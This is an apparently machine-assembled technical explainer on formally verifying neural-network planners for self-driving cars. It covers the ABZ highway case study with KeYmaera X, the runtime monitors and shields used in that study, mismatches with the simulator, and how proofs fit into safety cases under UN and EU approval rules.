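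Computation time grows roughly in proportion to the number of road users. At the intersection's average of 4 milliseconds each, processing 100 pedestrians, cyclists and cars on one thread would take 0.4 seconds, four times the interval between checks. Processing them in parallel would reduce this time. If a check fails or doesn't finish in time, the car carries out the last fail-safe manoeuvre it verified, such as braking to a stop.

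This approach replaces a proof about the network with a proof about each plan. A car with a poor network would still be safe but would brake often, and developers would learn about the network's mistakes on the road. The guarantee holds only if the sensors detect every relevant road user and the models cover what those road users do. When the car detects someone breaking a rule, it stops assuming that the rule will be followed. This protects later plans, but not necessarily the one the car is already carrying out.

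### When a network computes the reachable areas

Verification can be far slower with more detailed vehicle models. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2025) used a model with six state variables, including sideways speed and rotation. The verifier NNV took more than 10 seconds to calculate one step of the reachable set, much too slow for a moving car. The researchers therefore trained a transformer network on a million of NNV's results to predict the next set directly. This was over 100 times faster, taking about 0.1 seconds per step, or 0.08 seconds for another vehicle.

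The network's sets are close to NNV's but don't always contain them. For the self-driving car, they covered an average of 98.6% of the area of positions predicted by NNV after one step and 95.1% after five. Each step starts from the previous result, so the errors accumulate.

If the network misses even 5% of the area NNV calculates, the safety check can become unsound. Suppose NNV calculates that another car may be anywhere from 10 to 20 metres ahead, and the network returns 10.5 to 20 metres. A plan that brings the front of the ego vehicle to 10.3 metres would pass the check, although the other car might be there. NNV deliberately overestimates these areas, so the missing strip may be impossible to reach, but the network's output doesn't establish this. Predicting too large an area is less serious because it only makes the car more cautious.

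Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the network may cause a small number of wrong safety judgements. In their tests, it agreed with NNV on all 100 scenarios with one car and all 100 with two. If the scenarios are independent, 100 agreements out of 100 rule out only disagreement rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence. Running such a check several times a second in a car would require much stronger evidence. Fan and colleagues also demonstrate the network with five surrounding cars, but give no accuracy figures. The network was trained with one set of physical constants, such as a mass of 1,500 kg, so it would need retraining for a lorry.

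Enlarging each predicted area by a safety margin would restore soundness only if someone proved that the network's error never exceeds the margin. That proof is another verification problem, and the network is a transformer with eight blocks, larger than the transformers in the verifier competition. It is more practical to use the network to discard bad plans quickly and then run a sound check on the chosen plan. Gruber and Althoff's simpler models make such a check possible in milliseconds, so getting an answer in time doesn't require a learned approximation.

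## A complete case: a highway network with two to five cars

Michael Leuschel, Fabian Vu and Kristin Rutenkolk set a case study about a self-driving car on a highway for the 2025 meeting of ABZ, a conference on rigorous methods for designing systems. It includes a written specification, a configuration of highway-env and several trained networks, and its main safety requirement is that the ego vehicle doesn't collide. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, by Enguerrand Prebet, Samuel Teuber and André Platzer, covers every step from that requirement to the verification of two networks. Each network had driven 1,000 simulated runs without a crash, but verification showed that both were unsafe.

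### A model of one lane

The model has two cars on one straight lane. Neither car reverses or exceeds a top speed. The other car can have any acceleration that its engine and brakes allow, and can change it at any moment, so the proof covers a driver who brakes hard for no reason. The ego vehicle makes a new decision at least once every T seconds, not necessarily at regular intervals. Its braking strength can vary during the drive but never falls below a guaranteed minimum.

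In each cycle of the model, the other car picks an acceleration. The ego vehicle then picks one, or keeps its current acceleration if its last decision was less than T seconds ago. A car that has stopped or reached top speed gets an acceleration of zero, so braking never turns into reversing. Both cars then move according to the equations of motion, and the cycle can repeat any number of times.

The theorem holds for any sensible constants. For the networks, Prebet and colleagues used these:

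| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | V | 40 m/s |
| Longest time between the ego vehicle's decisions | T | 1 s |
| Car length | L | 5 m |
| Hardest braking by either car | c | 5 m/s² |
| Braking that the ego vehicle can always manage | b | 3 or 5 m/s² |
| Acceleration | A | 5 m/s² |

### Three cases for driving behind another car

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at speed v behind a lead car travelling at speed u, with a gap g between their bumpers. The ego vehicle's candidate acceleration is a, which is negative if it brakes. If the lead car brakes at its maximum deceleration c, it stops after another u²/(2c) metres, so the ego vehicle has to stop within g + u²/(2c) metres. The distance the ego vehicle needs to stop depends on a.

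| Chosen acceleration | Distance that must be less than g + u²/2c |
|---|---|
| Braking at b or harder | v²/2b |
| Braking more gently than b, but stopping within T seconds | v²/(−2a) |
| Anything else | vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/2b |

The first case uses b even if the car is braking harder, because its brakes might weaken to the guaranteed minimum before it stops. The second case covers a car that is nearly stationary. At 2 m/s, gentle braking at 2.5 m/s² stops the car in 0.8 seconds, so the third formula would give it a negative speed after one second. In the third case, the car is still moving at the next decision, and the condition is the RSS formula with the chosen acceleration in place of the maximum. If the chosen acceleration doesn't meet its condition, the modelled controller has to brake at b or harder.

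The guaranteed braking rate makes a large difference. When both cars travel at 20 m/s, the conditions require the following gaps.

| Action | Smallest gap if b = 3 m/s² | Smallest gap if b = 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 26.7 m | 0 m |
| Hold speed | 46.7 m | 20 m |
| Accelerate at 5 m/s² | 86.7 m | 45 m |

### What the theorem covers

Under the theorem, cars that start apart, with v²/2b less than g + u²/2c, never collide, however long they drive and whatever the lead car does within its limits. The theorem excludes drives that start closer together because the guaranteed brakes might not prevent a crash. To cover the moments between decisions, the proof uses an invariant in which T becomes the time left until the next compulsory decision.

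A second theorem covers an ego vehicle that has to stay clear of a car approaching from behind. To an observer moving at top speed, both cars appear to travel backwards, and a car that accelerates to top speed appears to stop. The argument about stopping distances then applies again, with acceleration in place of braking.

The two theorems don't combine into one about three cars, because the fallback is braking in one and accelerating in the other. The team verified its networks only for driving behind another car.

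KeYmaera X checked all the proofs, including those that connect the theorem to the network, in about three minutes of computing time. Analyzing each network took hours.

### From an acceleration to three scores

The controller in the theorem chooses an acceleration, but the single-lane network returns three scores, for braking, idling (holding speed) and accelerating. Prebet and colleagues therefore wrote a second controller that takes three arbitrary scores, carries out the top-scoring action and checks it against the safety conditions. They proved that this controller can do only what the first one can, so the theorem applies to it too.

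ModelPlex then produced a formula for the permitted decisions. The formula still contained quantities that the network neither receives nor sets, such as the current accelerations and the time of the last decision. The team removed these and proved the shorter version equivalent, assuming that the car's software carries out the top-scoring action correctly and keeps correct time. For the constants above, the property is:

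```
for all v, u and g with
    0 ≤ v ≤ 40,  0 ≤ u ≤ 40,  g ≥ 0,  v²/2b < g + u²/10

one of these is true:
    brake has the top score
    idle has the top score        and  v + v²/2b < g + u²/10
    accelerate has the top score  and  v + 2.5 + (v + 5)²/2b < g + u²/10
```

The network has no action for gentle braking, so that case disappears. The squared speeds remain, which is why the team used NCubeV.

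The network's inputs for these quantities are scaled as in the FASTER property, with distances in units of 200 metres (5V) and speeds in units of 80 m/s (2V). In the table, the ego vehicle's speed runs from 0 to 0.5 and the lead car's relative speed from −0.5 to 0.5. The lead car's relative position is at most 1 (200 metres) and includes one car length, so the largest gap in the table is 195 metres. The sideways positions and velocities are all zero because there is only one lane.

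Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues point out in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, another answer to the case study, that the safe distance can be longer than the distance the car can observe. An ego vehicle at 40 m/s with guaranteed braking of 3 m/s² needs 267 metres to stop. If a stationary car comes into range at 200 metres, the state is already outside the invariant. The verifier can't detect this problem, because the limit on position restricts the input region to lead cars within range. A network that passed would still need a further assumption, such as a lower speed limit. At 31 m/s, a car that holds its speed until the obstacle appears can still stop.

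### The assumption about cars three to five

The theorem covers only the ego vehicle (car 1) and the lead car (car 2). Cars 3 to 5 don't move in the model, but they have rows in the network's table and can change its decision, so the property has to allow for them.

Prebet and colleagues assumed that each of these cars is faster than the car behind it, so that car 2 can avoid hitting car 3 by braking.

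Speeds of 20, 22, 25 and 27 m/s for cars 2 to 5 satisfy the assumption, but not if car 4 slows to 21 m/s. The assumption rules out the approach to a traffic jam, where the cars furthest ahead are the slowest. It also rules out much ordinary traffic, since only one of the 24 possible orders of four different speeds satisfies it.

The speeds also have to stay in order, but the model allows a car that is pulling away now to brake a second later. The guarantee for two cars has no time limit, whereas for three or more it would last only as long as the other drivers happened to keep that order.

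The "two to five cars" are therefore the cars in the table, including the ego vehicle. One to four of them are varied, and the proof about motion covers one car.

### The first network

Prebet and colleagues trained their first network in highway-env's default traffic. They report that it had two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units and didn't crash in 1,000 simulated runs.

They then ran NCubeV on the property for two cars. After 3.6 hours, it returned 14,917 counterexample regions. These are flat-sided shapes in the input space that together contain every violation in the input region. In each of them, the network takes an action that the theorem doesn't permit, but that action doesn't necessarily lead to a crash.

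To find real crashes, the team started the simulator from representative inputs in these regions. There were 538 crashes in default traffic, and braking would have prevented them all. When the lead car made an emergency stop, the number rose to 3,593. If each region supplied one run, these counts equal 4% and 24% of the regions.

The 538 crashes happened in the same kind of traffic as the 1,000 safe runs, but from different starting situations. Prebet and colleagues suspect that highway-env starts its runs from a small part of the situations it allows, so ordinary testing would rarely reach the dangerous ones.

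The network did much worse in a harder test of another 1,000 runs, in which the lead car made an emergency stop and the ego vehicle could brake at only 3 m/s². The ego vehicle crashed in 996 runs, although all of them started inside the invariant, where braking in time prevents a crash. In training, it could brake at up to 5 m/s², and lead cars hardly ever braked. The test changed both conditions at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the crashes.

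### A monitor and a shield

The formula from ModelPlex can also check the network's decisions while the car is driving. Prebet and colleagues tried this in two ways. A monitor, based on VeriPhy, lets permitted actions through and replaces any other with the fallback, braking. A shield, based on Justified Speculative Control, picks the permitted action that the network rates highest. If the network chooses to accelerate when accelerating is forbidden but idling is permitted, the monitor brakes, while the shield can let the car hold its speed.

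Each result below comes from 1,000 runs. The default-traffic figures are the ones Prebet and colleagues presented at the conference. The reward is the simulator's score for a run.

| Traffic | | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Crashes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Average reward | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| Lead car brakes hard | Crashes | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |
| | Average reward | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |

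With either safeguard, a network that had nearly always crashed never crashed. In default traffic, the monitor reduced the reward by about 5% and the shield did not reduce it. This may be because idling and accelerating have the same effect at top speed, so a shield that swaps one for the other changes nothing there, while a monitor that brakes slows the car down.

The safeguards in these runs were less rigorous than the theory behind them. The monitor was an ordinary Python program, not the verified machine code that VeriPhy can generate. The shield normally checks that the traffic behaves as the model predicts and switches off when it doesn't. The simulator departed from the model so often that the shield would have been off most of the time, so the team checked only whether the state was inside the invariant. They also had to loosen the speed limits in that check because the simulator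 sometimes produced speeds below zero or above 40 m/s.

### The second network

The team changed the training to fix what had gone wrong. They started 80% of the training runs inside the invariant and gave each car a 15% chance, at every decision, of beginning an emergency stop. They made the network much smaller, with two layers of 16 units, because NCubeV's running time grows exponentially with network size. They also simplified the task by assuming that the ego vehicle can always brake at 5 m/s².

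In 1,000 runs behind a braking lead car, the new network never crashed. The earlier network crashed 996 times, but the new one also had better brakes in its test, which may explain some of the difference. If the runs were independent, the new network's result supports a crash rate below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, for starting situations like those in the test.

NCubeV nevertheless found 11,059 counterexample regions for two to five cars. Simulations from the representative inputs led to 4,852 crashes in default traffic and 8,713 (79% of the regions) when the lead car braked hard.

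| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 512 | 32 |
| Cars in the table | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Guaranteed braking | 3 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| Emergency stops in training | Very rare | Frequent |
| Verification time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes from these regions, default traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes from these regions, braking lead car | 3,593 | 8,713 |

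The second run covered more cars in about half the time, but this doesn't show how adding cars affects verification time. The second network had one sixteenth as many hidden units and also differed in its training and braking rate. In both runs, NCubeV listed every counterexample region, which often takes longer than proving a safe network safe, so the times also depend on how many violations each network had. A fair measurement would keep the small network and the constants fixed and run the verifier with two, three, four and five cars.

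The crash counts don't show which network is better either. A region can be tiny or large, and the number of regions depends on how the verifier divides up the unsafe inputs. The second network has fewer regions and more crashes, but it may still drive better on most roads.

### Where the model and the simulator disagree

Some of the trouble came from highway-env, which doesn't behave as the specification describes. The networks supplied with the case study use highway-env's usual manoeuvres, which change a car's target speed, here in steps of 5 m/s. If a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s chooses to brake, the target falls to 15 m/s and the car speeds up. In the specification, braking always slows a moving car. Similarly, accelerating can slow a car that is going faster than its new target.

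A proof based on the specification would therefore have covered actions that the supplied networks can't take. Prebet and colleagues switched the simulator to a setting in which the network chooses an acceleration directly, and trained new networks for it. That setting is also easy to misconfigure, because it takes a minimum and a maximum acceleration, not a list of actions. If the user lists three accelerations, such as −5, 0 and 5, the simulator spreads the actions between the first two, so the car gets −5, −2.5 and 0 m/s² and can never speed up.

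The switch means the results apply to the retrained networks, not the ones supplied. The team treated the specification as correct and the simulator as wrong. They concede that this isn't always the right choice, and that other projects may have no specification to rely on.

The other cars in the simulator follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula developed to study congestion. They keep traffic flowing smoothly and rarely brake hard. But the specification allows a lead car to brake at full force at any time, and a network that rarely encounters such braking may not learn to keep its distance.

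The third mismatch appeared in the second network's crashes. In 181 of the cases from default traffic and 40 of those with a braking lead car, the ego vehicle crashed even when it made an emergency stop, which the theorem rules out. This happened because the simulator advances time in small steps by Euler's method, which in its simplest form treats the speed as constant during each step, so a braking car travels slightly too far.

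Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s and the lead car at 10 m/s, and both brake at 5 m/s². The ego vehicle needs 90 metres to stop and the lead car 10, so a gap of just over 80 metres is enough. At ten steps per second, the simplest form of Euler's method gives stopping distances of 91.5 and 10.5 metres, which raises the required gap to 81 metres. At 100 steps per second, the required gap is 80.1 metres, so a gap of 80.5 metres produces a crash in the coarse simulation but not in the fine one. Prebet and colleagues call crashes caused by coarse time steps Euler crashes. With finer steps, these crashes disappeared, but almost all the crashes caused by the network remained.

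They conclude that highway-env, as it stands, is not reliable for training safe networks to control cars. The evidence supports this for the settings they examined. It's less clear how much better a network would do in a corrected simulator, because the second network had thousands of unsafe regions even with frequent emergency stops in training.

### Other answers to the case study

The conference proceedings contain five responses to the case study, including the one that uses KeYmaera X, according to the contents list on the bookseller Schweitzer Online's site. Most of the work described below puts a safeguard around the network or tests the driving statistically, without analysing the network itself.

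Vu, who helped set the case study, had already worked on a similar highway network. *Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models* (Vu, 2025) describes a shield written in B, a formal specification language. The network drives in a simulation, and the B model determines which actions are safe at each step. ProB runs the model, and its simulator SimB estimates from many runs how often something goes wrong. Adding the RSS rules to the shield made the driving safer. The estimates cover only the simulated runs, so they can expose weaknesses in the network and the shield but can't prove that none remain.

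Researchers have used Event-B, a relative of B, to prove safety conditions for RSS with goals, adding detail to the model step by step as the scenarios get more complicated. They treat the AI controller as a black box with a proven backup, so they don't need a network verifier.

*On The Road Again (Safely)* (Betancourt and Castiglioni, 2025) measures how well an ego vehicle controlled by an agent written in the modelling language Stark copes with disturbances. The results don't carry over to the supplied networks because the method is statistical and the agent isn't a neural network.

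Bombarda and colleagues kept the supplied networks and added an enforcer, which replaces the network's action with SLOWER whenever the gap is below the RSS distance. Two of the networks had learned to drive well, and two adversarial ones had been rewarded for crashing. Each run lasted up to 100 simulated seconds, with one or two decisions per second.

| Network | Lanes | Crashes without enforcer | Crashes with enforcer |
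|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0 of 100 runs | 0 of 300 |
| Normal | 3 | 10 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Adversarial | 1 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 300 |
| Adversarial | 3 | 100 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

The enforcer cut the total from 210 crashes to one, but 200 of the 210 came from networks that had learned to crash. The other ten, all on three lanes, are the only evidence that the enforcer helps normal networks. In its slowest configuration, it added only about 30 milliseconds per decision.

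With one version of the enforcer, the car never crashed but covered only about 80 metres in 100 seconds, which shows how little a count of zero crashes can mean. This version braked whenever the gap was smaller than a car at top speed would need to avoid hitting a stationary one. With the constants from the KeYmaera X study and one decision per second, that distance is at least 245 metres, so the rule would apply to every car within the 200 metres that the network observes. Once no car was in view, the normal network slowed the car to a halt by itself. With a version that also sped up when the road ahead was clear, the car covered 1.4 kilometres, again without a crash.

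The team used the model checker nuXmv to prove that the enforcer follows its rules, for example that it always selects SLOWER when the gap is too small. The proof doesn't show that SLOWER prevents a collision, which depends on how the cars move, and in the supplied configuration SLOWER only lowers a target speed.

The single crash with the enforcer happened on three lanes, at one decision per second. The network's table listed only the four nearest cars ahead, which left out the car in the ego vehicle's own lane. That car entered the table only as the ego vehicle overtook a car in another lane, and by then it was too late to stop. At two decisions per second, Bombarda and colleagues had no crash in 100 runs of the same kind, though they accept that rare failures may still be possible. Deciding more often lets the ego vehicle react sooner once the car ahead is in the table, but it doesn't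 put that car in the table any earlier.

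## What a verified property contributes to a safety case

Before a self-driving car goes on public roads, its developer usually has to convince an authority or an outside assessor that it is safe enough. The main document for this is the safety case, which makes claims about the car's safety and supports each one with evidence and an argument linking the evidence to the claim. Under the UN's new rules for automated driving, the safety case has to show that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

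A proof about a planning network can be one item of evidence in a safety case. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) points out that such a proof can't replace the safety case, because most of what makes a car safe lies outside the network.

### A short example

Suppose a verifier has proved the FASTER property for one varied vehicle. The part of a safety case that uses the proof could read as follows.

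The safety case claims that, on a dry motorway, the ego vehicle doesn't cause a collision by accelerating towards a slower car. The verified property is that the network never gives FASTER the top score when the ego vehicle is travelling at 24 to 26 m/s and a single car 60 to 75 metres ahead is 2 to 5 m/s slower.

The claim in a safety case is much broader than a verified property. Verifying more properties, for other speeds, numbers of cars and gaps between them, can support more of the claim. The rest depends on assumptions that no network verifier can check.

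| Assumption | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| The table shows the lead car, with the right distance and speed | Sensor readings compared with reference measurements, including at night and in rain |
| The ego vehicle can always brake at 4 m/s² | Track tests with worn tyres and a full load |
| The lead car never brakes harder than 8 m/s² | Recorded traffic and crash data |
| No vehicle without a row is in the way | Analysis of the rule that fills the rows, with more cars on the road than the table can hold |
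| The software carries out the top-scoring manoeuvre every second | Software and timing tests |

Some of this evidence should change the property. If the sensors measure distance to within 2 metres, a lead car with a true x of 65 to 80 metres can appear in the table at 63 to 82 metres. The property file then needs the wider interval, and a reviewer can check that the sensor tests and the file use the same figure.

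The weakest assumption limits the whole safety claim. If perception misses the lead car in one encounter out of 10,000, the network receives input showing an empty road and may well accelerate. Proving more properties of the network won't reduce the rate at which perception misses cars.

### What the standards and Regulation 157 require

ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a network accelerating towards a slower car while every sensor and brake is working. Zhao and colleagues describe the standard's goal as minimising unsafe scenarios, both those the developers know about and those they don't. A counterexample turns an unknown unsafe scenario into a known one that the developers can fix. A proof rules out one kind of unsafe decision throughout its input region, including in situations nobody thought to test.

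ISO/PAS 8800 extends the safety argument to AI components in road vehicles, and UL 4600 to autonomous products as a whole. According to Ghalan and colleagues, such standards are hard to apply to networks that drive directly from camera images. The standards assume that developers can list the ways a component may fail, and this is hardest to do for the networks that drive best. None of the three standards requires a formal proof.

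UN Regulation 157 is an approval rule for automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on motorway-like roads and can hand control back to a driver. According to the United Nations treaty record, it entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties. The original speed limit was 60 km/h. The amended text, United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows up to 130 km/h and includes rules for lane changes.

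The regulation's general requirement is that the system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The manufacturer demonstrates compliance through track tests, tests on public roads and an inspection of its safety approach, so a car can gain approval without formal proof. But the regulation also contains numerical conditions, some of which translate well into network properties.

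### The cut-in rule as a property

In a cut-in, a slower car moves into the lane just ahead of the ego vehicle. Regulation 157 requires the ego vehicle to avoid a collision if the other car keeps its speed, its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and there is enough time left. The time to collision is the gap divided by the difference in speed, w. It must satisfy

time to collision > w/(2 × 6) + 0.35

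at the moment when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. Multiplying both sides by w gives a condition on the gap:

gap > w²/12 + 0.35w

This is the distance the ego vehicle closes if it holds its speed for 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². The first term is the cruise-control invariant that Teuber and colleagues used, with a braking rate of 6 m/s². At a speed difference of 10 m/s, the ego vehicle must avoid a collision whenever the gap is above 11.8 metres.

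| Part of the rule | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Gap, both speeds, and the other car's sideways position and movement | Input region |
| Avoiding the collision | Output condition (SLOWER has the top score), justified by a separate proof about motion |
| The other car keeps its speed | Assumption in that proof |
| The movement has been visible for 0.72 seconds | Perception tests and the timing of decisions |
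| Braking at 6 m/s² within 0.35 seconds | Brake tests |

As with the safe-distance rule, most verifiers need boxes inside this curved boundary. One such box covers gaps of 12 to 15 metres and speed differences of 9 to 10 m/s. On the scale used for the FASTER property, these correspond to an x from 0.085 to 0.1 and a relative speed from −0.125 to −0.1125. Everywhere in this box, holding speed for another second would leave too little room to brake, so requiring SLOWER is justified.

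The sideways features need more care. If cars are 2 metres wide and lanes are 4 metres wide, a car cutting in from the left has its centre 2.7 metres from the ego vehicle's centre line when the rule applies. Its relative y is then about −0.169. The lane test from the section on writing properties counts a car as in the lane only if its relative y is between −0.125 and 0.125, so a property restricted to cars in the lane would miss this one. The FASTER file misses every cut-in because it fixes all sideways velocities at zero.

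Timing makes the property even harder to satisfy. The other car's movement may become visible only 0.72 seconds before the reference moment, and the ego vehicle must be braking within 0.35 seconds after that moment, which leaves a total of 1.07 seconds. A network that makes one decision per second may not detect the movement until a full second after it becomes visible, leaving 0.07 seconds for the brakes to respond. With two decisions per second, at least 0.57 seconds remain.

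The input region must therefore also include earlier tables, in which the other car is still mostly in its own lane and the gap is up to 7 metres longer. In those tables the network has to brake in response to the other car's sideways speed. A planner that waits to brake until the other car has crossed the lane marking may satisfy a property written for the reference moment and still crash.

A proof based on the highway invariant doesn't cover a cut-in at 12 metres. With the ego vehicle at 25 m/s, the other car at 15 m/s and both able to brake at 5 m/s², the invariant in the KeYmaera X study requires a gap of more than 40 metres. Regulation 157 can require the ego vehicle to handle this cut-in only because it lets the manufacturer assume that the other car won't brake. When the lead car hasn't just cut in, the ego vehicle must avoid a collision even if the lead car brakes as hard as it can.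 A safety case therefore needs at least two properties, each with its own motion proof.

### Cars that the sensors haven't detected

Regulation 157 also covers vehicles outside the observed set. If the system detects no car approaching from behind in the target lane before a lane change, it must assume that one is at the limit of its rear sensors' range, travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower.

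Unless a country has more specific rules, the lane change must not force the imaginary car behind to brake harder than 3 m/s², starting 0.4 seconds after the manoeuvre begins. The gap must also not fall below the distance the ego vehicle covers in one second. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 100 km/h on a road with a limit of 130 km/h, the imaginary car travels at 160 km/h and closes at 16.7 m/s. It comes 6.7 metres nearer before it brakes and another 46.3 metres nearer while braking, and 27.8 metres must remain, so a car whose rear sensors reach less than about 81 metres can't make this lane change.

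The developer of a planning network could copy this idea by putting an imaginary car into an empty row. A property about LANE_LEFT would then also cover real cars beyond sensor range, as long as they travel no faster than the assumed speed. The developer would first have to change highway-env's default table, because it leaves out most vehicles behind the self-driving car.

The regulation also restricts lane changes when a car two lanes away may move into the same space. König and colleagues found this "double merge" in their highway planner, and a network can avoid it only if its input includes a row for that car.

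### Approval rules in late 2026

Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two texts, each under a different international agreement. GlobalAutoRegs lists the texts as UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. A government approval authority reviews the safety case under UN Regulation 185, and a designated assessor reviews it under Global Technical Regulation 26, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

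Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object. The regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them object. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects it to take effect in January 2027.

Both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring of cars in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Draft guidance, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, sets the required level at that of a competent and careful human driver and does not presume that any one way of showing this is best. A manufacturer can therefore submit a formal proof but does not have to. Details may still change, since safety-case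 provisions and end-to-end networks are on the agenda GlobalAutoRegs lists for the working group's next meeting, from 7 to 11 December.

Monitoring could make proofs more useful, because cars in service can record how often a proof's assumptions fail, which the proof itself doesn't show. For example, if the safety case assumes that lead cars brake at no more than 8 m/s², the manufacturer can count how often one brakes harder.

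*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* has set EU rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. It combines tests with documents in which the manufacturer must describe how it chose its scenarios and what methods and tools it used. A proof about the planner would fit in these documents. The EU scheme caps registrations at 1,500 a year for each vehicle type. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) begins to lift the cap with automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h, which does not involve a highway planner.

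Britain supported the UN rules, and its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar yardstick, a careful and competent human driver.

The United States supported them too, but its performance rules are at an earlier stage. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned rule from the road-safety agency NHTSA that would start by asking the public how to assess automated driving. NHTSA eventually expects to use objective, practicable and repeatable tests. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* reported in July 2026 that the administration was developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reported that the government has also proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars. In a car without a pedal, nobody on board could brake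 if the planner failed to.

### Proof, scenario tests and road mileage

| Evidence | What it covers | What it misses | After the network changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Every table in the input region | Traffic outside the region, errors in the assumptions, and how often anything happens | Run the same property files again |
| Scenario tests in simulation | The whole driving system in chosen situations | Variations between the runs, and differences between the simulator and the road | Repeat the simulations |
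| Road driving | Real sensors, brakes and people, in the proportions in which they occur | Rare and dangerous situations | Earlier kilometres count for less |

Of these test methods, road driving is the most realistic and the slowest. Ghalan and colleagues cite a calculation for an interstate highway with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres. Showing statistically that a self-driving car does better than that would take about 6.62 billion test kilometres. A fleet of 1,000 cars averaging 60 km/h day and night would need more than twelve years, and the software would change many times in that period. The total distance can also mislead because, as Zhao and colleagues note, further kilometres on the same quiet highway add very little evidence.

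In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, scenario tests are best at finding unsafe situations that nobody had imagined, while formal methods have the widest coverage but use the least realistic models. They also expect formal methods to save the most work after an update, because often only a small part of the proof changes. This is true of a theorem about motion, which doesn't depend on the network's weights, but the network query has to run again in full and may fail.

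Developers can also search for failures instead of running a fixed list of scenarios. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) calls this falsification and describes it as effective at finding bugs. But a search that finds nothing gives a weaker guarantee than a proof.

### Are bounded proofs too narrow to matter?

None of the rules above requires a proof, and a company preparing for approval could reasonably decide to do without one. The FASTER property covers only a 15-metre band of gaps behind one car on an otherwise empty road, while the authority also wants to know about rain, roadworks and pedestrians. The EU rules define unreasonable risk as a risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. Making that comparison requires a rate, which a proof does not provide. For a company with limited staff,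 better sensor tests may improve safety more than another forty property files.

Verifiers can find faults that testing misses, as happened with the first network in the KeYmaera X study. That network completed 1,000 runs without a crash, so an approval process that relied on those runs would have passed a dangerous planner.

Ghalan and colleagues offer weaker support from a different kind of network, which steers from camera images. They trained one version in clear weather, fog, darkness and low sun, and it stayed in its lane for three laps of a simulated urban road in each condition. They then used linear bounds to calculate how far the steering could drift if the strength of the fog or darkness varied along the road. The calculation took a few minutes and allowed any strength from none to full at each of 133 points, about 14 metres apart. Test drives would have to cover 10¹³³ combinations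 even with only ten strengths at each point.

The verifier did not certify the network in fog or at night. It found patterns of changing strength for which the average steering error exceeded the tolerance by 18% in fog and 21% at night. Nobody has driven these patterns, and real fog is unlikely to change every 14 metres in the most harmful way. In low sun, the verifier certified the network although it had drifted 2.19 feet on the road, the entire margin allowed. The verdicts are therefore only a rough guide to danger. Ghalan and colleagues call their evidence of failures between test cases preliminary.

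The objection holds for approval as a whole, because no set of properties published so far comes close to covering what an authority has to judge. It is a much weaker reason to skip verification during development, where finding a single counterexample that leads to a crash when replayed justifies the effort. In the safety case, a proof is most useful for a narrow claim that testing handles badly, such as that the cut-in rule holds across a range of gaps and speeds.

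### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer who finds a verified property in a safety case can work through these points.

1. Ranges: ask for every interval in metres and metres per second, with its source. An interval without a source may be there because the proof failed on a wider one.
2. Vehicles: get separate figures for how many vehicles the network observes, how many the property varies and how many are on the modelled road.
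3. Remaining rows: find out whether they hold zeros or fixed cars, and check that the claim is limited to that traffic.
4. Excluded traffic: list every constraint between vehicles and ask what real driving it removes. Check how many decisions from recorded drives fall inside the region.
5. Decisions: compare the interval between decisions in the proof with the one in the car, and look for measurements showing that SLOWER brakes as hard as the proof assumes.
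6. Tool: record the verifier, its version and settings, and whether its method is sound. Confirm that the network file it analysed is the one installed in the car.
7. Timeouts: ask for every query that ended without an answer. If the verifier proved 37 of 40 lane arrangements, the claim must leave out the other three.
8. Counterexamples: ask for a replay of each kind under the requirement's own braking limits, and for a new proof if the developers retrained the network afterwards.
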